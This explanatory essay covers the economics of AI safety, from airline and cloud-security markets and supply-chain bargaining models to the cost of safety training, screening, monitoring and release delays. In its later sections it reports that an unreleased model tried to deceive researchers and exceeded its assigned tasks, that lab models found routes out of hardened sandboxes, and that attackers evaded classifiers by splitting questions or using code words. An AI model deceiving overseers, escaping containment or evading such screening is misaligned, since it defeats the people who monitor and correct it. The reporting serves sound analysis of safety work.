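Airline passengers have at least as much reason to care about safety as drivers, but airlines seldom mention it in their advertising. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, asks why. In standard theory, two competing airlines should want to offer different levels of safety, because selling different products lets both charge more. Savage's model has one airline with a high chance *S*<sub>H</sub> of completing a flight without a crash and another with a lower chance *S*<sub>L</sub>, charging *p*<sub>H</sub> and *p*<sub>L</sub>. A passenger who values avoiding a crash at θ chooses the safer airline if

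$$\theta > \frac{p_H - p_L}{S_H - S_L}$$

If a safer airline has one fewer crash in ten million flights and charges $5 more, only passengers who value avoiding a crash at more than $50 million will pay the difference. At the $9.4 million per life that the US Department of Transportation used in 2016, the extra safety is worth 94 cents a ticket, so the airline could earn at most $141 more on a flight with 150 passengers if they all knew about the difference. In practice passengers cannot see it, so airlines do not expect higher fares for being safer. Savage notes that similar airlines in the same region usually have indistinguishable safety records.

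An airline has a reason to be careful even when nobody notices. If a crash would cost it $500 million, it should spend up to $50 a flight to cut each flight's risk of crashing by one in ten million, even if ticket sales don't change. But that figure includes only the losses the airline would pay for itself, and insurance reduces those further.

Share prices give a rough measure of what crashes cost airlines. An event study compares a company's return around an accident with the return expected from the rest of the market's movement. If shares in an airline worth $2 billion fall 3% on a day when they were expected to fall 1%, investors have put the cost of the accident at 2% of the airline's value, or $40 million.

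Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, found that shareholders lost about $4.5 million on average after an accident, which is very little compared with the total harm. They found little or no drop in passenger demand after accidents before the US government deregulated the airlines in 1978, and only weak signs of one afterwards.

Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, separated crashes that were the airline's fault from those that were not. Shares fell significantly when the airline was to blame and showed no clear reaction otherwise. Higher insurance premiums explained part of the loss, and Mitchell and Maloney attributed the rest to damaged reputation. Their result supports the idea that markets can punish carelessness if someone establishes who was careless. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*,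 found large share price movements after accidents but attributed them to short-term trading in airline stocks. They concluded that such movements do not directly motivate airlines to be safer.

Aircraft manufacturers have more at stake because a design flaw casts doubt on every aircraft of the same type. *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (Chalk, 1987) found an average loss of $21.3 million after fatal crashes that raised questions about the aircraft's structure. Regulation and lawsuits could not explain the whole loss, so Chalk attributes part of it to market forces.

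### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's losses on the 737 MAX were far larger, but they came late. The aircraft's MCAS software could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In October 2018, a false reading triggered it on a Lion Air flight, and all 189 people on board died. Boeing's shares fell about 7% that day, then recovered and reached a record high on March 1, 2019. Nine days later, the same software brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157.

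Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, and the grounding in the United States lasted 20 months. By January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost at more than $18 billion, including compensation to airlines and extra production costs. A year later it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of deceiving the regulator, with $1.77 billion going to airlines and $500 million to victims' families.

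After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the cause was still in dispute. Boeing drew attention to Lion Air's maintenance and the pilots' actions, and investors could believe that the airline was at fault. Airlines also had few alternatives, because Airbus was the only other large manufacturer and had already sold years of future production of its competing model. In June 2019, with the MAX still grounded, the owner of British Airways signed a letter of intent to buy 200 MAX jets.

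Some customers had even rewarded Boeing for avoiding a precaution. Airlines wanted an aircraft that their existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training. A US House committee found in 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if such training proved necessary. That promise gave Boeing a strong reason to play down MCAS, because the regulator might have required the training if it had focused on the system. Southwest was an expert buyer, but its contract accounted only for the cost of training, not for the risk of going without it.

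### Security failures in software and the cloud

Attackers constantly test software companies' products, and investors react when those products fail. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004), in *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value*, found that companies lost about 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a breach. Campbell, Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2003), in *The Economic Cost of Publicly Announced Information Security Breaches*, found a significant loss only when attackers had reached confidential data. Telang and Wattal (2007) estimated that software vendors lost about 0.6% of their market value for each vulnerability made public in their products. Some of these losses may reflect investors' initial alarm more than any later loss of business.

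In 2017, thieves stole the personal data of some 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax. Its shares lost about a third of their value within days but recovered within two years, and its revenue did not fall in 2017 or 2018. Its paying customers were mostly lenders, and the people whose data it lost had never chosen Equifax, so they could not take their business elsewhere.

Microsoft changed course under pressure from buyers. In 2001 two computer worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread through its web server software, and the research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both to look at alternatives. In January 2002 Bill Gates wrote a memo to all employees, *Trustworthy Computing*, saying that security should come before new features. The memo led Microsoft to stop much of its work on Windows for about two months while thousands of engineers looked for flaws. Microsoft put the cost at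 around $100 million. It later required security reviews as part of developing its products. Microsoft was already dominant and remained so, and nobody can tell how many customers the effort kept.

In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel set up to investigate major incidents, reported in April 2024 that the intrusion was preventable, that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate", and that other cloud providers had protections Microsoft lacked. The State Department had discovered the intrusion through detailed activity logs that Microsoft charged extra for, so customers on cheaper plans were less likely to notice a breach.

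Customers did not leave in large numbers. Revenue from Azure, Microsoft's main cloud service, grew 29% in the quarter after the report. Moving a large organization's email, files and user accounts to another provider can take years, and many did not want to try. In May 2024 Microsoft's chief executive nevertheless told staff to put security above all else, and the company tied part of senior executives' pay to it. Political pressure probably influenced these changes more than lost sales did, since the US government was both a major customer and the author of the criticism. The government dismissed the members of the board that wrote the report in January 2025.

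Security has had a clearer effect on sales through certification. Companies that buy cloud services commonly ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines the vendor's controls, or a certificate under the international standard ISO 27001. US federal agencies generally require authorization under FedRAMP, a program that began in 2011. A vendor without the right document may be ruled out before buyers compare products, so certification gives vendors access to those customers. It does little to set one certified vendor apart from another, and it does not rule out a breach, since Microsoft had FedRAMP authorization when the hackers read officials' email.

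### How far AI resembles these industries

Safety paid best where buyers could compare it, and AI buyers have nothing quite like the IIHS badge. AI models have many published test results, but labs often choose which to advertise. Providers can also change a model at any time, which may make an old score misleading, whereas a car stays much the same after its crash test. Judging by the passenger-side crashes, even a good common test would mainly improve what it measures, so testers would need to keep adding cases that developers had not prepared for.

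Blame is also harder to assign in AI than in aviation. After an air crash, investigators recover the flight recorders and publish a cause, often after a year or more. When an AI system gives harmful advice, the fault may lie with the model, the deployer's instructions, the documents it was given or the user's question, and usually no public investigator determines which. That doubt may protect AI providers, as it protected Boeing between the two 737 MAX crashes. But a flaw in an AI model, like the flaw in the MAX, is present in every copy, so once someone traces a serious failure to the model, all its customers have reason to worry at once.

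A company that relies on an AI model often bears the harm when the model fails, as a driver does in a crash, and this helps safety sell. The comparison doesn't hold for people harmed by a model someone else chose, who are more like the other driver or the people whose data Equifax lost. AI customers can also leave faster than Boeing's or Microsoft's could, unless they have built too much around one provider.

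Because every carmaker had to fit seat belts, none could undercut the others by leaving them out. But once every car had belts, careful companies lost part of their advantage. An AI company that supports strict rules for the whole industry may likewise be giving up a selling point in exchange for protection against being undercut by less careful rivals.

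## How the return on safety is split between model providers and the firms that use them

An AI provider often sells its model to another firm, the deployer, rather than directly to the end user, and the deployer adds safety work of its own. Both companies pay for safety, and how much each earns from it depends on how they bargain with each other and on how deployers compete.

### What a deployer spends

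In Tsoy's model, one provider serves several competing deployers, such as the travel agencies described earlier. Events happen in this order:

1. The provider chooses how much safety training to give its model, and pays for it.
2. Each agency negotiates a fee with the provider.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

At each step the companies anticipate the later ones, so the model is easiest to follow from the agencies' spending backwards. An agency's cost of serving one customer is

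$$c = a + \frac{b}{n^{\beta}}$$

Here *n* is the total amount of safety data behind the agency's version of the model. The cost of serving a customer with a perfectly trained model is *a*, which includes the cost of any accidents that no training can prevent. The accident penalty *b* is the extra cost per customer when the model has only one unit of safety data, and *β* measures how quickly accidents become rarer as data accumulates. If *a* is $10, *b* is $2 and *β* is 1, serving a customer costs $12 with one unit of data, $10.20 with ten and $10.02 with a hundred. The first units save far more than later ones. Tsoy takes this shape from scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors decline as its training data grows.

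An agency adds data until the last unit costs as much as it saves. Let *λ* be the price of a unit, and let *A* be the profit the agency loses when its cost per customer rises by $1. The agency then aims for a total of

$$k = \left(\frac{\beta b A}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

If *A* is $5,000, *b* is $2, *β* is 1 and a unit of data costs $1, then *k* is the square root of 10,000, or 100 units. One more unit would save the agency about 99 cents, slightly less than its price.

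If the accident penalty quadruples to $8, the agency's target *k* doubles to 200. Accidents become half as frequent, but each costs four times as much, so the agency's accident cost per customer rises from 2 cents to 4. When data prevents accidents less effectively, the same increase in the penalty raises spending by more but reduces accidents by a smaller proportion. With *β* at 0.5, quadrupling the penalty multiplies the target by 2.5 but reduces accidents by only 37%.

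### Why the provider invests too little

The target *k* includes whatever the provider has already done. The provider's data fits any one agency's business less well than the agency's own data does, so *x* units from the provider replace only *x*<sup>*ρ*</sup> units at each agency, where *ρ* lies between 0 and 1. If *ρ* is 0.5, 25 units from the provider replace 5 at each agency and 100 units replace 10, but the provider's work helps every agency at once.

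The provider pays for safety training before it negotiates a fee with an agency. The two sides bargain over what the agency gains by using the model rather than doing without AI. The provider gets a share *φ* of that gain, where *φ* is its bargaining power, and the agency keeps the rest. If better safety training saves an agency $10 and *φ* is 0.5, the fee rises by $5. Economists call this a hold-up problem, because one side bears the whole cost of an investment and then has to share the return.

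Tsoy compares the provider's choice with the investment that would maximize the combined profits of all the companies. Suppose that agencies pay a subscription that covers the provider's running costs plus a fixed sum, and that they still add some data of their own. With *m* agencies and a price of *λ*<sub>p</sub> for each unit of the provider's data, the two amounts are

$$x_{\text{market}} = \left(\frac{\phi m \rho \lambda}{\lambda_p}\right)^{1/(1-\rho)} \qquad x_{\text{industry}} = \left(\frac{m \rho \lambda}{\lambda_p}\right)^{1/(1-\rho)}$$

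The provider invests *φ*<sup>1/(1−*ρ*)</sup> times the amount that would be best for the industry. If *φ* and *ρ* are both 0.5, it invests 0.5<sup>2</sup>, or a quarter, of that amount.

With ten agencies and provider data at 50 cents a unit, the best amount for the industry is 100 units, but the provider stops at 25. Going from 25 to 100 would cost the provider $37.50. The ten agencies would each save five units of their own data, worth $50 in total, but the provider's fees would rise by only $25, less than its cost. The agencies would gain as a group by paying for the extra data, but each negotiates alone, so none offers to.

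In this case, the finished product is just as safe when the provider does less safety work, because every agency still reaches 100 units by adding 95 of its own instead of 90. The industry loses $12.50 in total to duplicated work.

The provider's investment also does not depend on *b*. If regulators quadruple the fines on agencies, the agencies raise their total investment from 100 units to 200, and the provider's stays at 25. In Tsoy's analysis of token-based fees, moving part of an existing penalty from the agencies to the provider changes neither safety nor profits, because the provider passes the cost on through higher fees. Liability changes behavior only if it adds to the total that the companies pay.

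### How competition among deployers raises spending

Deployers, by contrast, tend to spend more on safety than is best for the industry's profits. Tsoy uses a number, *γ*, to measure how similar their services are. It is close to 0 if customers see the services as unrelated and close to 1 if they see them as nearly interchangeable. If *γ* is 0.5 for the same ten agencies, an agency whose cost per customer rises by $1 loses $5,000 in profit. Its competitors together gain $3,750 from customers who switch, so the industry loses only $1,250.

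An agency deciding how much to spend on safety considers its own $5,000. If the agencies could agree to maximize their joint profits, they would use the $1,250 figure and choose 50 units each. Competition makes them spend twice that, because much of what each agency gains from fewer accidents comes at its competitors' expense, and these gains cancel out when all the agencies do the same.

This is excessive only from the companies' point of view. Customers benefit because lower costs lead to lower prices. Combined profits and customer benefits are highest at about 97 units, which is almost what the agencies choose. That calculation excludes harm to customers that no company pays for. Tsoy shows that including it raises the ideal level if training can prevent most of the harm.

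Competing agencies spend more on safety than a cartel would, but a market with many agencies can still produce less safety than one with a few large ones. Each additional agency reduces the others' sales, and an agency with fewer customers has less reason to invest in safety. With ten agencies, making their services more alike also lowers safety spending until *γ* reaches about 0.9.

Competition also explains why the type of fee matters. A fee per token raises the cost of serving each additional customer, so the agency loses business to competitors. In the example, each dollar the provider collects this way reduces the agency's profit by about $1.23. The agency therefore agrees to a lower fee, and the provider cuts its investment from 25 units to about 16.

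If the provider's data cost so little that the agencies added none of their own, the provider alone would determine how safe the product was. It would recover only a share *φ* of the gain, but competition makes each agency value safety at four times its worth to the industry. With subscription fees, the provider would therefore invest less than is best for the industry only if its bargaining power were below 25%.

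*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) finds a related result for quality in general. It analyzes a market with one provider and two deployers, which pay the provider to train its AI model further on their data. Policies that make the deployers compete harder on quality, such as rules against misleading claims, lower the deployers' profits and raise the provider's. Stronger price competition can have the opposite effect. A provider therefore has a commercial interest in customers being able to tell good AI products from bad ones, even if its deployers do not.

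How much deployers overspend depends on Tsoy's assumption that an agency's own safety work helps nobody else. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes instead that one deployer's verification, the work of checking what AI systems do, also produces legal precedents, tools and knowledge that others can use. Each deployer pays the full cost of its checks but gets a small part of the benefit, so all of them check too little. They check even less if they pay for only a fraction of the harm they cause. Tsoy's assumption suits training on an agency's private booking records, but it suits the discovery of a new type of attack much less well, because every other deployer can use the warning.

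### The limits of Tsoy's model

Tsoy derives these results from theory and does not test them on data from real companies. The numbers above are illustrative, and the provider's shortfall depends heavily on *φ* and *ρ*. If *φ* were 0.9, the provider would invest 81% of the best amount instead of 25%.

The model leaves out catastrophic risk and assumes that all deployers have the same costs, although a bank may lose far more from a wrong answer than a game studio would. When Tsoy allows costs to differ, the provider responds to its customers' combined needs, and the results are similar but harder to interpret. The model also assumes that deployers know how much safety work the provider has done. If they cannot see it, they will not pay more for it, and the provider also needs the reputation premium described earlier.

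Tsoy's main version has a single provider. In an extension, Tsoy finds that competing providers or freely downloadable models would reduce fees without changing how much the provider invests in safety. A deployer with a better alternative can demand a discount but still values each improvement as before. This holds only if switching is costly. Otherwise, providers would undercut one another until none earned anything from its customers, and they could not recover their spending on safety.

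### How a weak safety rule can backfire

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard for deployers never reduces safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that it can if the companies divide their revenue differently. In this second model, a provider and a deployer first agree on how to share revenue. The provider then brings the product to some level of safety, and the deployer can raise it further. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds.

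With an equal split, each company adds 0.25 and the product's safety reaches 0.50. Suppose a regulator then requires the deployer to reach 0.40, which is below the current level. The provider now knows that the deployer must reach 0.40 even if the provider does nothing, so it stops investing and safety falls to the legal minimum of 0.40.

| Rule | Provider's safety work | Final safety | Provider's profit | Deployer's profit |
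|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Deployer must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Provider must reach 0.50 and deployer 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With this split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 backfires, and a lower one has no effect. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, some weak rule backfires whenever both companies get part of the revenue.

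Safety rules that bind both a model provider and a firm that uses its model can make both richer. Each would like the other to do more on safety, but neither will do more itself, because it would pay the whole cost and get half the revenue. A binding rule assures each that the other will do its part. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies call for regulation.

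In Laufer's model, the provider's share of revenue is already fixed, so it loses nothing by making the deployer pay for compliance. In Tsoy's, the two negotiate the fee after the provider has done its safety work, and a deployer facing a large compliance bill will pay the provider less. If the law required 120 units of safety data, Tsoy's agencies would each add 115 instead of 95, and the provider would stay at 25. A very strict rule could still make agencies give up AI or drive the provider out of the market. The danger that Laufer and colleagues describe therefore seems greater under long revenue-sharing agreements than where customers can renegotiate or leave.

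### How a careful incumbent can let in less careful rivals

A provider may also have to compete with newcomers that take less care over safety. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) considers an established company and a newcomer that each divide their training data between performance and safety. The established company must meet a stricter safety standard to protect its reputation, because it has more users and the press and regulators watch it more closely. Safety and performance partly conflict, so the stricter standard makes its model perform less well.

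The amount of data a newcomer needs to match an established company's performance depends on how much data the established company has. When the established company has little data, the newcomer needs about as much. As the established company gains data, its safety standard becomes the main limit on its performance, and the newcomer can match it with less data. With a scaling exponent estimated from real language models, in a middle range, multiplying the established company's data by 16 multiplies the newcomer's requirement by only about 8. Beyond that range, the newcomer's requirement stops growing, so the established company could not keep the newcomer out even with unlimited data.

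Research that reduces the alignment tax, the performance given up for safety, can protect an established company's market position even if no customer pays extra for safety. If the company has a very large dataset and halves this loss, a newcomer with no safety standard needs about 7.7 times as much data as before to match its performance.

Jagadeesan and colleagues think this helps competition because it weakens the largest companies' advantage. They also warn of a "race to the bottom for safety", because the newcomers win customers with models that break safety standards more often. The paper's model does not show whether the newcomers survive once they are large enough to attract the same scrutiny as the largest companies.

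The result depends on what customers care about. The published version, *Safety versus performance* (2025), states that users choose the best-performing model as long as it meets its company's safety standard, and that companies do not compete on price. It leaves testing whether language models follow the predicted pattern to future work. Tsoy's agencies would behave differently, because they pay for accidents themselves and would add the cost of a careless newcomer's errors to its price. The newcomer's advantage should be largest where the harm falls on people other than the buyer.

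Regulators can reduce the performance advantage a newcomer gets from a looser standard by holding it to nearly the same standard as the established company. The closer the two standards are, the more data the newcomer needs to enter the market. If the established company has unlimited data, halving the newcomer's advantage multiplies its data requirement by about 8 when the advantage is large, and by about 15 or more when it is small. Equal standards would protect careful companies from careless ones but make it much harder for new companies to enter the market.

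## What safety work costs in performance, computing and release dates

Several of the arguments so far depend on the size of the alignment tax. If customers can switch easily, even a 10% tax might be too much. Labs and academic researchers have measured parts of it. The loss of performance is often small or avoidable, and the cost of screening customers' prompts for dangerous requests has fallen from about a quarter of a model's running cost to about 1%. Losses from delaying a model's release are much harder to reduce.

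### Lost performance

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used human feedback to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The new model did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI reduced this loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training. InstructGPT then beat GPT-3 at choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, but still lagged in reading comprehension and translation. The main steps of the new training took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

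Many newer models reason through a problem in writing before they answer, and safety training can disrupt that reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the resulting loss, which it calls the safety tax, by comparing the same model's reasoning score before and after safety training:

$$\text{safety tax} = \max(0,\ R_{\text{before}} - R_{\text{after}})$$

If a model solves 80% of a set of mathematics problems before the training and 74% afterwards, the tax is 6 percentage points. If it solves at least 80% afterwards, there is no tax.

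Much of this loss may come from the examples of safe reasoning used in training, which developers often take from another model or from human writers. The model then has to learn an unfamiliar way of reasoning along with the safe answer. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests this idea by rewriting the examples to resemble the model's own output. On two sets of examples, this raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% and 21.2% compared with ordinary training on the same sets, and the models stayed as safe. Reasoning suffered more when the examples differed more from the model's own writing. Gains this large also reflect how much the ordinary method had damaged reasoning, so a lab that already trains its models well would probably gain less.

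Other methods try to avoid the loss from the start. *SAVeR²* proposes choosing moderately difficult training examples and giving the model several rewards that a computer can check. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic documents to the text a model first learns from, and reports only a marginal effect on general ability. The paper argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety method if it is simple and reduces capability only slightly.

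Better reasoning may make a model safer. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared how well 32 models resist attacks, and the three safest were all reasoning models. A model that reasons through a request before answering may be better at recognizing an attack. But two of the three came from OpenAI, which may simply have put more work into their safety. According to the same study, further training, or teaching a model to imitate another one, can weaken its safety. A lab that keeps improving a model may therefore have to repeat some of the safety work.

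Test scores are also a poor guide to lost sales. Customers are much more likely to notice that a model refuses harmless requests than that it scores slightly lower on a mathematics exam. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the research, recommends measuring safety, users' preferences and usefulness together instead of assuming that safety must make a model less useful.

### The computing cost of screening

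Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on screening. It uses models called classifiers to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first system added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

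That system checked the prompt and the answer separately, so attackers could get past it by splitting a dangerous question into harmless-looking pieces or by having the model answer in code words. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two checks with one that reads the answer together with the prompt. Attackers found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt, but screening took 50% more computing.

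The team then put a check that uses little computing in front of the one that uses more. The first check reads every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the total. It can be overcautious because it sends doubtful exchanges for a second look instead of blocking them. Together with newer classifiers and more efficient software, this cut the computing needed for screening by a factor of 5.4.

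The first check accounted for the largest share of the remaining extra computing. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already computes while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computing. The final system uses less than a fortieth of the computing needed for the single, more intensive check, and Anthropic puts its extra computing at about 1%. The table applies the paper's ratios to the original 23.7%, so the two middle figures are approximate.

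| Screening system | Extra computing |
|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompts and answers | 24% |
| One check that reads both together | 36% |
| Cheap check first, then an expensive one | 7% |
| Probe first, then a stronger check | 1% |

The system that used the least computing was also the hardest to defeat. In 1,700 hours, testers found no single method that got detailed answers to all eight of the test's dangerous questions. The system flagged only 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic. A lab that also screens for other dangers, such as hacking, will need more checks and may block more harmless requests.

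For a provider that spends $1 billion a year running its models, the improvement would cut the annual cost of screening from $237 million to about $10 million. The paper has 29 authors, all at Anthropic. Even if they had all worked on it full-time for a year, at a cost of $1 million each, the savings would cover that $29 million in less than two months.

### Watching models in development

OpenAI needs more computing to monitor models that it is still training and testing. In July 2026 one of its security tests turned into a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring, which aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that this monitoring increases computing use by about 20%. Liu Xiaojie (2026) explains in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*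 that the 20% is a share of the computing used to run the monitored models, not of OpenAI's whole computing budget, and that it varies widely between tasks. If the monitored work took up a quarter of a lab's computing, monitoring would add 5% to the total.

This overhead may fall, as it did for Anthropic's screening, which added about as much when it was new. But OpenAI's monitors probably have a harder task. They have to judge whether a long series of actions went beyond what the model had permission to do, while a classifier looks for a few dangerous subjects. The amount of work to monitor is also growing. OpenAI was monitoring most internal and external uses of its models by November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

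Containing models also takes computing. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company built an offline environment for training and testing, then had its strongest models look for ways out. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to isolate a program) and new routes to the internet.

Labs disclose little about how much staff and computing they reserve for safety research. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing it had secured by then, to be used over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that amount. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI again shifted resources toward safety in August 2026. Even a full account of such budgets would overstate how much safety work takes away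 from product development, because some safety research also improves the product, as it did with InstructGPT.

### Models held back

A lab can also lose sales because it finds a problem shortly before release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on September 28 it announced that it would not release the model yet. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help, but that in internal tests it tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI needed to balance that ability against unauthorized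 behavior.

Customers want a persistent agent that doesn't open their files or accounts without permission. Part of the delay was therefore ordinary quality control, which a lab with no interest in catastrophic risk might also have done.

The decision probably did OpenAI little harm in the short run. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so customers had a recent model to use. OpenAI was also short of computing capacity. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan. A company that is turning customers away gains less from a better model, although it might be able to charge more for one. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

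Pausing training can have longer-lasting effects. In August OpenAI stopped part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run stayed on hold after that. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company still expected to release new models soon but that the pause would affect later ones. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the pause hurts its competitive position. Outsiders cannot easily check how much of such a delay is due to safety. Liu Xiaojie quotes online commenters who suspected that labs might use safety to explain training runs that had gone badly.

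A pause sets a lab back further if each model helps build the next. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves this kind of self-improvement. A lab that only delays a release can keep using the finished model for its own research. If the lab stops training, or judges the model too risky to use even internally, later models may also be delayed.

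Labs can also release a model to a few customers first. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to participants in its Glasswing program and offered to cover the first $100 million of their costs. Fortune (2026) cited early estimates that Anthropic could later charge them about five times the price of its previous model, Opus. At that price, a fifth of the usage would bring in the same revenue, though Mythos presumably costs more to run. Sometimes the government asks for the restriction. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration wanted to approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer.

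### What a month's delay costs

In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its prospectus, the company warns investors that such precautions could slow its gains relative to its rivals. It also discloses that model versions no more than six months old brought in over 80% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. With total revenue of about $17 billion, that gives a rough ceiling on the monthly revenue exposed to delay:

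$$\frac{0.8 \times \$17\ \text{billion}}{3} \approx \$4.5\ \text{billion}$$

Anthropic would lose this much only if every customer using a recent model stopped paying for a month. They would instead keep using the model they had, which would be a month older. The 80% figure shows that customers move to new models quickly when these are available, but not that they would leave if the next one came late.

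Anthropic's growth gives a better idea of the loss. Mowshowitz puts its revenue growth at 45% over the quarter, or about 13% a month. If all of this growth depended on new models, and a one-month delay stopped it for a month before Anthropic caught up at once, the company would forgo about $0.7 billion in revenue, less than a sixth of the ceiling. It would also save the cost of serving the customers it did not gain.

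The larger danger is that customers leave and don't come back soon. If a rival took 2% of the $4.5 billion and kept it for a year, Anthropic would lose about $1.1 billion, more than the month's growth. A rival could do this by releasing a much better model during the delay. But customers seem fairly patient, judging by the third quarter. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models did poorly for a while compared with OpenAI's, and blames this for part of the slowdown in growth, yet revenue still rose by almost half.

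### Which costs can fall

Better techniques have already reduced the performance lost to safety work and the computing needed for screening. Better safety training can also make delays rarer, because the model is less likely to fail its final tests. Testers can save some time by running more tests at once.

Other delays are harder to shorten. If a model fails its tests, the lab has to find the cause, retrain the model and test it again. Watching how a few hundred customers use a model for a month delays its release to the rest by a month. In Associated Press' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), Amodei presents such delays as time to build the model properly, comparing Anthropic to a driver who could go at 200 miles an hour but chooses 90.

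Industry-wide limits, such as those OpenAI has proposed, would make delays less costly for each lab by holding back its competitors too, but the lab would still miss out on some new sales.

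## How errors and hallucinations limit what AI is worth to a business

Safety work pays off most directly by reducing errors. A business that hands a task to an AI model saves labor, but it must either check the result or bear the cost of the mistakes. A more reliable model reduces both expenses, so the provider can charge more.

### The value of a delegated task

The value of handing over one task is

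$$V = w - c - e \times u \times L$$

Here *w* is the labor saved and *c* is the cost of checking the result. The error rate *e* is the share of results that contain a mistake, *u* is the share of those mistakes that nobody catches, and *L* is the loss from each uncaught mistake.

Suppose an insurer uses a model to draft replies to claims. Each draft saves $40 of a clerk's time and takes $10 of a supervisor's time to check. The model makes a mistake in 5% of drafts, the supervisor misses 20% of those, and each missed mistake costs $1,000. Missed mistakes then cost $10 per draft on average, so the insurer gains $20 per draft. Without the supervisor, mistakes would cost $50 per draft on average, and the insurer would lose $10 per draft.

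| Error rate | Value with checking | Value without checking |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20.00 | −$10.00 |
| 1.25% | $27.50 | $27.50 |
| 0.5% | $29.00 | $35.00 |
| 0.1% | $29.80 | $39.00 |

At an error rate of 0.5%, the insurer can stop checking and earn $35 per draft, because checking would cost $10 per draft and prevent only $4 in losses. Skipping the check is more profitable at any error rate below 1.25%. Each percentage point of improvement is worth $10 per draft below that rate but only $2 above it, where the supervisor catches most mistakes anyway.

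Removing the need for checks can raise the total gain much more than the gain per draft, because checking limits how many drafts the insurer can use. If a check takes ten minutes, one supervisor can approve 48 drafts in an eight-hour day, worth $960 at the original error rate. If the insurer handled 1,000 claims a day and didn't need to check the drafts, it would gain $35,000 a day.

The formula leaves out the model's fee, which can be large. Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting costs an average of $26.54 per task in one set of demanding tests, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a profile by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. A fee that high would exceed the $20 gain, though a claims letter should need far less computing than a task in those tests.

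An insurer also needs evidence before it stops checking drafts. If 240 drafts in a row contain no mistakes, the insurer can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1.25%. If a missed mistake cost $100,000, the rate would have to be below 0.0125%, and the insurer would need about 24,000 drafts in a row without a mistake to be equally confident. It would have to start counting again whenever the provider changed the model.

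People who check AI output may pay less attention as mistakes become rarer. If the error rate fell from 5% to 1.25% but the share of errors that reviewers missed rose from 20% to 80%, just as many mistakes would still get through.

### Errors over many steps

AI agents carry out long tasks in many steps, and a mistake at any step can spoil the result. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the agent never repairs a mistake, the chance of completing *n* steps is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. At 99% reliability per step, an agent completes 100 steps only 37% of the time, compared with 90% of the time at 99.9% reliability.

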